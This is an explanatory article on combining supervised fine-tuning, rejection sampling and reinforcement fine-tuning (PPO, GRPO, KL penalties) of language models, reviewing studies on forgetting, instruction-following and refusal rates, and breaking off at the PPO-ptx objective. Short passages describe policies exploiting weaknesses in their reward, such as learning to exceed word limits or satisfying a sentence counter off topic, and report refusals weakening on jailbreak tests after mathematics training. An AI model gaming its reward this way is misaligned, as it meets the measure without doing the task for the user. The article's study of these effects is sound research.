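# Combining supervised data and rejection sampling with reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

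## Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, and the two ways of combining them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, after which it continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example responses, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

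Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability a model gives to supplied example responses. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains the model on its own responses, weighted by a reward. This improves whatever the reward measures but can degrade what it leaves out. For example, a model trained only on mathematics problems may get worse at keeping to a word limit. Developers therefore often add supervised learning to reinforcement fine-tuning, either by including supervised examples in the updates or by filtering the model's own samples before training on them.

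### One prompt, two updates

In SFT, the training set pairs a prompt, such as "Explain photosynthesis in exactly three sentences", with a demonstration, a response that a person or a stronger model wrote. The training program runs both through the model, adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to each successive token of the demonstration, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise that sum. The model generates no text during this step, and the program doesn't count sentences, so if the demonstration has four sentences, the update pushes the model towards writing four.

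In a reinforcement update, the model generates several responses, called rollouts. Suppose there are four, with five, three, four and seven sentences. A program counts the sentences and, without needing a correct answer for comparison, gives the three-sentence rollout a reward of 1 and the others 0. The update then raises the probability of that rollout and lowers the probability of the others.

Researchers refer to the model in training as the policy and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ when its parameters are $\theta$. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) defines the SFT loss as an average over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations. With $N$ prompts $x_i$, each paired with a demonstration $y^\star_i$, it comes to

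$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y^\star_i \mid x_i).$$

Training moves the parameters so as to reduce this loss. Beside that direction stands the gradient of REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement method from which the later ones descend ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average):

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,1\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)\right]$$

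$$\text{REINFORCE:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Both lines contain $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely. They differ in where the response comes from and in the number that multiplies the gradient. This number is always 1 in SFT, while in REINFORCE it is the advantage, which is the reward $r$ minus a baseline $b$, such as the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so a constant added to every weight cancels out. But it makes the gradient much less noisy, as Lambert explains, and this matters when most rewards are 0 or 1 and there are few rollouts.

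*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) accordingly describes SFT as a special case of the policy gradient, with samples from a fixed dataset and an advantage fixed at 1. The algebra is correct, but unlike the general policy gradient, SFT never trains the policy to make a sampled response less likely, because the advantage is always positive. And because the policy did not generate the responses, an SFT step does not estimate the gradient of the policy's expected reward. SFT can, however, raise the probability of a response that the policy would almost never have generated.

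*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, extended this comparison to a list of methods, describing each by the source of its responses and a "gradient coefficient". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) used the same scheme. The table also uses it but leaves out the KL penalty, a separate term discussed below.

| Method | Source of the response | Weight on its gradient |
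|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | 1 |
| Training on filtered samples | The policy, now or at an earlier stage | 1 if the response passes, 0 if not |
| REINFORCE | The current policy | Reward, usually minus a baseline |
| PPO | The policy, at most a few updates ago | Advantage times a probability ratio; 0 where clipped |
| GRPO | The policy, at most a few updates ago | As PPO, with the advantage relative to a group |

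Responses sampled from the current model are on-policy data; responses from any other source are off-policy. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so training systems often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the batch is slightly off-policy because the model has changed. The system can correct for this because it can record the probability that the old model gave to each token. Human-written demonstrations have no such record. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that most methods for learning from offline data set the missing probability to 1, which introduces bias.

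### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Repeated steps on the same rollouts can move a policy too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the movement with a clipped ratio. For each token $t$, let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and let $A_t$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

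$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If a token had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it and belongs to a good response, the update stops pushing once the probability passes 0.12. If it belongs to a bad response, the pushing stops below 0.08. When the policy has moved the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the full gradient remains.

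Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit, though the second average was negative because of one task. The experiments used small networks, so they are weak evidence for the size of the effect in a language model.

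PPO normally estimates the advantage with a value model, a further network that predicts the reward from the text so far. As Wang and colleagues point out, a standard PPO set-up for language models has to hold four models in memory: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a reference model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) removes the value model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

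$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The rewards for the four photosynthesis rollouts are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The three-sentence response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the others get about −0.58 each. GRPO applies each response's advantage to every token in that response.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives correct responses a larger advantage when they are rare. In a group of 64, the number of samples per question in *DeepSeekMath*, a lone correct response gets an advantage of about 7.9, whereas in an evenly split group each correct response gets 1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division for this reason. He notes that prompts the model almost always fails then count for less, though a rare success on a hard prompt may be just what the model should learn from.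 If all the rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, they form a zero-signal group. Every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, so a model that never writes exactly three sentences cannot learn to do so from this reward.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from where it stood at the start of a batch. It does not stop many small steps from adding up. For that, developers use a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They keep a frozen copy of the model, usually the one that came out of SFT, as the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

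$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, the training program scores each rollout under both models and estimates the divergence as the difference between the log-probabilities. The penalty becomes large when the policy assigns high probability to text that is nearly impossible under the reference model. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term in the loss.

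The prompts $x$ in that formula come from the reinforcement stage. *DeepSeekMath*, which set $\beta$ to 0.04, used about 144,000 mathematics questions, so its penalty measured drift only in answers to mathematics questions. The penalty may still protect other abilities indirectly, since all tasks share the same parameters, but nothing in the objective guarantees it. According to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty altogether.

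### Where rewards come from, and what counts as following an instruction

The reward for a rollout comes from a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks a definite property, such as whether the final number is right, the code passes its tests, or the response has three sentences. A reward model is a second neural network that developers train on human comparisons to score responses. Given a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, training minimises $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, which teaches the reward model to score the preferred response higher. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1.

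On the photosynthesis prompt, a sentence counter accepts any three sentences, even if they are off topic. A reward model can assess the explanation, but may favour a longer, richer one and fail to penalise it for having four sentences. A policy that optimises hard against either reward will tend to exploit its weakness.

Research on reinforcement fine-tuning mostly uses "following instructions" to mean keeping to explicit constraints on format, length, language and content, though the phrase can cover almost anything a user asks for, including tone and tact. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual test, IFEval. It has 541 prompts, each containing one or more instructions drawn from 25 types that a simple program can check. These types cover format (put the whole output in JSON, use an exact number of bullet points),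 length (a number of words, sentences or paragraphs), language, and content (include or avoid a keyword, add a postscript). The photosynthesis prompt falls just outside the set because IFEval's instruction on sentence count asks for "at least", "around" or "at most" a given number.

IFEval produces four scores. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as a success only if the response meets all its instructions, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. Each has a strict and a loose version. The loose version also checks the response with the asterisks used for bold type, the first line, the last line, or a combination of these removed, so that an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" does not cause a failure. Zhou and colleagues warn that it also passes some responses that should fail, since a response over the word limit may meet it once a line is removed. In their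 November 2023 test, the same GPT-4 responses scored 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.4% on loose instruction-level accuracy. An IFEval score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses, and a difference of a few points between two papers may come from the measure alone.

All four scores ignore whether the response is true, useful or on topic. Later benchmarks add more varied constraints and combine them. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, and notes that most tests with checkable constraints still centre on English. It also reports that researchers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve precise instruction-following. The same kind of checker can therefore supply both the training reward and the later score. When it does, a higher score may reflect practice on those constraint types more than a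 general tendency to follow instructions.

### The two families and their aims

The first family adds supervised data to the reinforcement updates. Lv and colleagues write the combined gradient as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ stands for whoever wrote the supervised responses and $\mu$ sets their weight. The left-hand term is REINFORCE without a baseline and the right-hand term is SFT. From the existence of this single objective they conclude that the two signals do not intrinsically conflict. That is a weaker result than it sounds. Any two losses can be added together, and the sum does not prevent one term from pulling a parameter up while the other pulls it down. Whether they cooperate depends on the data and on $\mu$. The supervised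 data may be replay, meaning material for skills the model already has, as when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement stage of InstructGPT in 2022. Or it may consist of demonstrations for the very task that the reward measures.

The second family filters the policy's own responses instead of using outside ones. In rejection sampling, the developer draws several responses per prompt, keeps those that a verifier or reward model scores well, and trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. This amounts to a policy gradient that gives kept responses a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0. The developer can run rejection sampling as a separate stage before reinforcement learning, or apply the filter within each policy gradient update to select which rollouts or prompts to use.

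Developers use these methods for different purposes, and evidence that a method serves one purpose does not show that it serves another. One aim is to keep old abilities. A pretraining experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, run without reinforcement learning, shows that further training can weaken them. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on code, scored 25.0% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, but after further training on mathematics alone it scored 12.2%. Training on the same amounts of code and mathematics mixed together gave 29.3%. However, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mixed model scored 17.6% without tools, against 21.9% for the model trained on code and then mathematics. A fair test of this aim compares old skills before and after training, with IFEval as one of the measures, and also measures the gain on the new task.

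Another aim is to teach the model to do what it cannot yet do. Lv and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning often works poorly with weak models or on very hard tasks because exploration never reaches a reward. Even where it works, it may mostly make existing abilities more reliable. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but not the chance that at least one sample was correct, and suggests that its choice of questions and its simple sampling method may be partly responsible. Demonstrations can supply solutions that the policy would not find by itself. Rejection sampling needs at least one successful sample, and replay of old data is not meant to provide new solutions.

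Some methods aim instead to stabilise training by preventing collapse and reducing swings caused by noisy gradients. A supervised term still provides a gradient when every rollout in a group has failed, and a filter can remove groups that provide no learning signal. But Lv and colleagues warn that SFT often curtails exploration and may overfit to the demonstrations. A run can look very steady because the policy has stopped exploring.

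## What reinforcement fine-tuning damages, and by how much

In 2022 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on human preferences had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks, an early example of what researchers call an alignment tax. Later work mostly concerns reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers and which write out a long chain of thought before answering. These models solve harder problems than earlier models but often break simple instructions. It is unclear how much of this comes from reinforcement learning, because many reasoning models have also gone through SFT on reasoning traces, and reasoning at length can itself cause a model to fail to follow an instruction.

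### How training on one skill weakens another

All of a model's skills share the same parameters, so an update that makes a correct solution to an equation more likely also slightly changes how the model answers a request for three bullet points. If the training prompts include such requests and the reward counts bullet points, a harmful change lowers the reward and later updates reverse it. If the prompts are all mathematics problems, the change doesn't affect the reward, so the reward produces no gradient to correct it.

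Reinforcement fine-tuning can also make responses worse on the prompts used in training. Suppose a prompt asks for the solution to an equation in under 100 words, and the verifier checks only the solution. If 400-word rollouts are correct more often than 80-word ones, GRPO will tend to give the long rollouts positive advantages and the short ones negative, which trains the model to exceed the word limit.

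Habits from the training task can spread to other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Alibaba's pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. They then prompted it for five facts about axolotls, which it had to obtain by calling a tool. Before training, the model wrote one correct call. After training, it wrote the same call but didn't stop there. It wrote a request for the tool's output, simulated further interaction and repeated the call, and the checker marked the response wrong.

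### Instruction-following in reasoning models

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that adds instructions to mathematics problems. Its 420 prompts use problems ranging from school exercises to competition questions. Each prompt includes one to three of 15 constraints that a program can check, such as answering in under 500 words, using no commas or ending with a set phrase. Hard accuracy is the share of responses that meet every constraint, and soft accuracy is the average share of constraints met.

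Among 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy, at 50.7%. Larger models did not always score higher, as a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters scored 41.4%, below Qwen3-4B at about 44%. The constraints also made most of the models worse at mathematics, with the share of problems Qwen3-14B solved falling from 71.4% to 64.3%. These results don't show what training changed, because they include no measurements from before training.

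Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. In the three models they examined, responses with longer reasoning met fewer constraints. Harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so this pattern alone does not show that length is the cause. They therefore lengthened the reasoning by appending the word "Wait" each time a model was about to stop, and soft accuracy on school-level problems fell steadily as they did this more often. In another test, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. The hard accuracy of Qwen3-32B rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The gain in hard accuracy suggests that the model had not lost the ability to meet constraints.

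Reasoning can cause such failures even without further training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on IFEval with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The prompt lowered the scores of 13 of the 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on loose instruction-level accuracy, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points. The researchers read the responses and found that reasoning often helped models meet structural requirements, such as valid JSON, and some wording requirements. It hurt when the model focused on content and overlooked a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

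Li and colleagues also measured attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes the next one. Models gave less attention to the words of the constraint while writing the answer if they had reasoned first. This fits the distance explanation but does not prove it, since attention weights only imperfectly show what determines a model's output. In training, a replay set of short answers without reasoning may not help a model that fails only after reasoning at length.

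Models are worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on instructions about the language, format or length of their reasoning. Every model followed the instructions in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces, and compliance fell as the problems got harder. A reward that checks only the final answer gives no credit for following such instructions, but this benchmark, too, tests finished models, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement fine-tuning reduced compliance.

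### Separating reinforcement from SFT on reasoning traces

To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to train copies of one model in different ways. Fu and colleagues did this with about 40,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with SFT on 18,000 correct reasoning traces from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, another with GRPO using a reward for correct answers, and a third with SFT followed by GRPO. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with larger starting models, using 40,000 demonstrations from Qwen3-32B for SFT and 48,000 problems for GRPO.

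| Starting model and study | Instruction test | Before | After SFT | After GRPO | Mathematics score: before, SFT, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Fu and colleagues | MathIF, hard accuracy | 16.0 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 13.6, 23.1, 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Fu and colleagues | MathIF, hard accuracy | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 20.7, 29.1, 32.6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, Cheng and colleagues | IFEval, strict instruction-level | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 75.5, 87.7, 87.4 |
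| Gemma-3-12B-IT, Cheng and colleagues | IFEval, strict instruction-level | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 | 80.9, 80.3, 82.9 |

The mathematics score is an average over several benchmarks in the first two rows and the MATH500 score in the others. GRPO did clearly less damage than SFT in three of the four rows, but the instruction score fell in all four.

The MathIF results are fragile. Fu and colleagues started from models without instruction tuning, whose scores were already low. On 420 prompts, a two-point difference is about eight responses and could easily be chance, so only the losses of Qwen2.5-7B stand out. Running GRPO after SFT changed hard accuracy by less than one point in each of their four starting models, but hard accuracy was already down to about 8% after SFT and could not fall much further.

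The SFT losses on IFEval look very large, but part of them may come from the format of the answers. Cheng and colleagues evaluated the SFT models with thinking mode switched on. Both models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test on which guessing would do better, so they must have failed to give answers the scorer could use. The same problem may have affected their IFEval scores. Gemma's loss after GRPO may be small because the model learned little in training, gaining only 2.0 points on MATH500 against 11.9 for Qwen.

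The damage also depends on the details of the reward. Fu and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for including the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. With this addition, GRPO lowered the hard accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B less, to 14.5%, but the mathematics average reached only 24.8%, compared with 28.4% without it.

A further experiment continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had already gone through SFT on reasoning traces, and gave no reward to rollouts above a length limit. Before this training, the model's hard accuracy was 17.1% and its mathematics average was 36.1%. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy rose to 19.1% but the average fell to 28.7%. With a limit of about 4,000, hard accuracy was 16.9% and the average was 40.0%. With a limit of about 8,000, hard accuracy fell to 14.3% and the average was 39.8%. The differences in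 hard accuracy are also small, but soft accuracy fell with each increase in the limit. Whether reinforcement learning helped or hurt thus seems to have depended on the length limit.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can even restore abilities that SFT has weakened. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) followed a model through both stages on a card game in which it had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Accuracy on this test peaked early in SFT and then fell, although accuracy under the training rule kept rising.

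PPO recovered part of the loss but rarely beat the early peak. It also worked only when started from the middle of the SFT run, between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when roughly 40% to 80% of rollouts earned a reward. Jin and colleagues explain that PPO needs a balance of successes and failures to learn. In GRPO, a group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail provides no signal, as described earlier.

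They saw a similar but uneven recovery on public benchmarks after SFT on reasoning traces and then reinforcement learning on mathematics. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average over six out-of-distribution tests fell from an early peak of 55.3% to 51.1% at the end of SFT, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 54.6%. IFEval, which measures instruction-following, fell from 61.4% to 52.1% and recovered only to 52.3%. Because the researchers chose that early checkpoint for its high out-of-distribution score, some of the measured drop may be due to chance.

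### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Mathematics problems don't train a model to refuse harmful requests, so refusals can decline in the same way. Cheng and colleagues measured refusals with WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. GRPO on mathematics lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's refusal score from 29.4% to 21.0% on WildJailbreak and from 74.0% to 66.3% on WildGuardTest. Gemma's score fell by less than two points on each. After SFT, Qwen scored 3.9% on WildJailbreak and 24.5% on WildGuardTest, while Gemma scored 6.2% and 48.9%.

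However, the safety tests cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, so a model that is still reasoning at that point is stopped before it can refuse. This could explain some of the fall after SFT. The Qwen result should also be read cautiously because a base model's refusals do not come from dedicated safety training, whose effects a developer would want to protect.

Jin and colleagues found smaller changes. The safety score of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 74.5% to 70.1% during SFT and rose to 72.9% after reinforcement. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 67.0% to 59.5% and then rose to 65.2%. Together, these results suggest that reinforcement on mathematics can weaken refusals by several points but that SFT on reasoning traces is the greater risk. They do not cover other safety behaviour, such as how a model acts when it uses tools over many steps.

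### RL's Razor: forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the most direct case that reinforcement fine-tuning causes little forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robotics model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and science, they used correct responses from stronger models. Because a model trained more cautiously forgets less but also learns less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two. Performance on older tasks hardly changed as models learned the new task through reinforcement, but it fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

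To find out why, they built a toy task from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A small network had to label each image with any digit of the same parity, so for an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

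The digit task has many perfect solutions. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Reinforcement rewarded any label with the right parity, so the network could keep giving the correct labels it already tended to give. As with the language models, reinforcement reached high accuracy with less forgetting than SFT.

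Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under every method. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],\qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained between 34% and 58% in the toy task. The divergence is convenient for developers because they can measure it without data for the old skills. A KL penalty on the training prompts still doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its performance on other tasks, but models that drift more on the training prompts tend to lose more on other tasks.

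If forgetting depends on divergence, SFT on the right labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement does. One experiment tested this with an "oracle": for each image, the closest distribution to the network's original output that contained only correct labels. In effect, this keeps the network's preferences among the correct labels and removes the wrong ones. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement did. In another experiment, SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement itself. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on what the model learns to output than on the training algorithm.

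The link with rejection sampling is exact in one respect. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over responses and $S$ the set of correct ones. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct responses,

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$. This is the distribution that rejection sampling produces by discarding incorrect responses. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the closest successful policy under certain conditions, but note that neural networks do not generally meet them.

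They also tested whether reinforcement fine-tuning causes less forgetting because it trains on incorrect responses as well as correct ones. On the science task, training only on the current model's correct samples caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which uses both correct and incorrect responses but takes them from other models, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The source of the data therefore mattered more than the use of negative examples.

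The study's main language-model comparison used only one model, with three billion parameters, and the study cannot explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt old ones. It plots older language skills on a single scale that combines six benchmarks, including IFEval, so gains on one benchmark can mask a loss on another.

### Retaining by Doing: why the model's own samples help

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four instruction-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following IFEval-style instructions, the knowledge test MMLU, or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They then measured the average drop on the MATH benchmark, the other two tasks, and the two refusal tests that Cheng and colleagues used.

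The experiments compared three training methods. SFT used correct responses from a larger Llama model, Self-SFT used correct responses the model itself had generated before training, and reinforcement fine-tuning used GRPO with five rollouts per prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Countdown, SFT gained 25.5 points on the task and lost 36.4 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 60.4 and lost nothing on average. On instruction-following, SFT gained 25.2 points and lost 27.8 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 18.4 and lost 3.4.

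Self-SFT did not prevent forgetting. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. Self-SFT uses samples from the initial model, which become off-policy as the model changes. Two passes over a small fixed set can also move the model far from the distribution that produced the samples, so the KL argument for rejection sampling does not rule out forgetting here. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model learned the target task less well. SFT on samples regenerated at the start of each epoch caused little or no forgetting and matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task. This suggests that samples can be fresh enough to limit forgetting without being regenerated at every step.

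The usual theory would predict the opposite result, with reinforcement causing more forgetting than SFT. SFT minimises $\text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, and this quantity becomes large if the model gives very low probability to responses that the ideal policy produces. Reinforcement with a KL penalty minimises $\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which can stay small even if the model produces only one kind of good response and loses the others.

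Chen and colleagues tested this expectation with simple curves. They represented the ideal policy as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve over the old knowledge, SFT forgot less, as expected. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new curve, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and reinforcement had lost 0.70.

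The result reversed when the model itself had two curves. SFT, trained only on samples of the new task, moved probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reinforcement moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. This setup favors reinforcement because the second curve begins with exactly the share of probability that the new task needs. Reinforcement also caused forgetting when the new task lay further away.

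Further tests on language models ruled out some other explanations. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction-following. REINFORCE, which doesn't use GRPO's advantage estimate, learned less than GRPO but still forgot much less than SFT.

The two studies disagree about how closely KL divergence tracks forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which means a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The correlation may be low partly because they pooled different tasks. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Self-SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points. Divergence may therefore be useful for comparing runs on one task, but a fixed threshold would not carry over to another.

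### Which skills survive, and why the studies seem to conflict

Neither study predicts which skills reinforcement will damage. Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of this, in which a model first selects a strategy and then carries it out. For a new prompt $x'$, let $M$ be the set of strategies that work. Let $S$ be the set that training supports most strongly, where training prompts count for more if they resemble $x'$. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training, the probability that it selects a working strategy after reinforcement is

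$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M\mid x')}{\pi_0(S\mid x')}.$$

Suppose a model initially responds to a tool request with a single call 60% of the time, a call followed by more text 30% of the time, and something else 10% of the time. Only the single call is correct. If training favours the first two strategies equally, the success rate rises to 0.6/0.9, or 67%. If it favours only the second, the success rate falls to zero. The same training can therefore improve performance on one task while ruining it on another.

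The theory also gives a reason why SFT causes more forgetting. SFT supports only the demonstrated strategy, so the alternatives disappear even if they would have worked. Reinforcement supports every strategy that solves a training problem, so strategies that solve the same problems survive or disappear together. Demonstrations from a teacher whose methods differ from the student's should therefore do more harm. This fits the results for Qwen3-32B's demonstrations, which lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten of them.

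There is some direct evidence of this shift in strategies. Cheng and colleagues classified 16 responses to each of 240 questions and found that the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement. But the formula assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed, that training prompts do not overlap, and that training runs to its limit with a vanishing KL penalty. No one can list a real model's strategies in advance either, so the theory is more useful for explaining losses after the fact than for forecasting them.

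Most of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from confusing the claim that reinforcement fine-tuning forgets less than SFT with the claim that it forgets nothing. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen lost 6.6 points on IFEval after reinforcement and 44.2 after SFT. Reinforcement was much safer, but a developer would still notice a 6.6-point loss.

The remaining differences probably have several causes. Chen and colleagues rewarded instruction-following directly in one of their three tasks. In the other two, IFEval was one of five tests in an average, so a ten-point loss on it would lower the average by only two points. Gains on other tests can hide such a loss completely. While Qwen lost the 6.6 points on IFEval, its score on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%.

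The amount of training also differed. Cheng and colleagues generated about 1.6 million rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens each, roughly 12 times as many as Chen and colleagues used for the instruction-following task. MathIF places its constraints on mathematics problems, where the pressure towards long reasoning is strongest and a reward for correct answers can conflict directly with a word limit. Shenfeld and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, tested old skills on separate prompts, where this conflict does not arise.

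## Adding a supervised replay loss to each reinforcement update

A replay loss adds a gradient for older skills that the reward does not measure. With it, each reinforcement update also raises the probability the model gives to text that uses those skills. The best-known version is PPO-ptx, which OpenAI used in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The "ptx" stands for "pretraining mix".

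Machine translation researchers had already combined a likelihood term with a reward for whole sentences. These rewards then came from automatic metrics like BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The researchers' supervised examples came from the same task that the reward measured, so the likelihood term guided and steadied learning, whereas PPO-ptx uses such a term to keep other abilities.

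### The PPO-ptx objective and procedure

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They applied SFT to demonstrations from paid labelers and then used PPO with a reward model that had learned from the labelers' rankings. Labelers preferred the resulting models, but scores on several public benchmarks fell below those of GPT-3. To repair this, the researchers maximised

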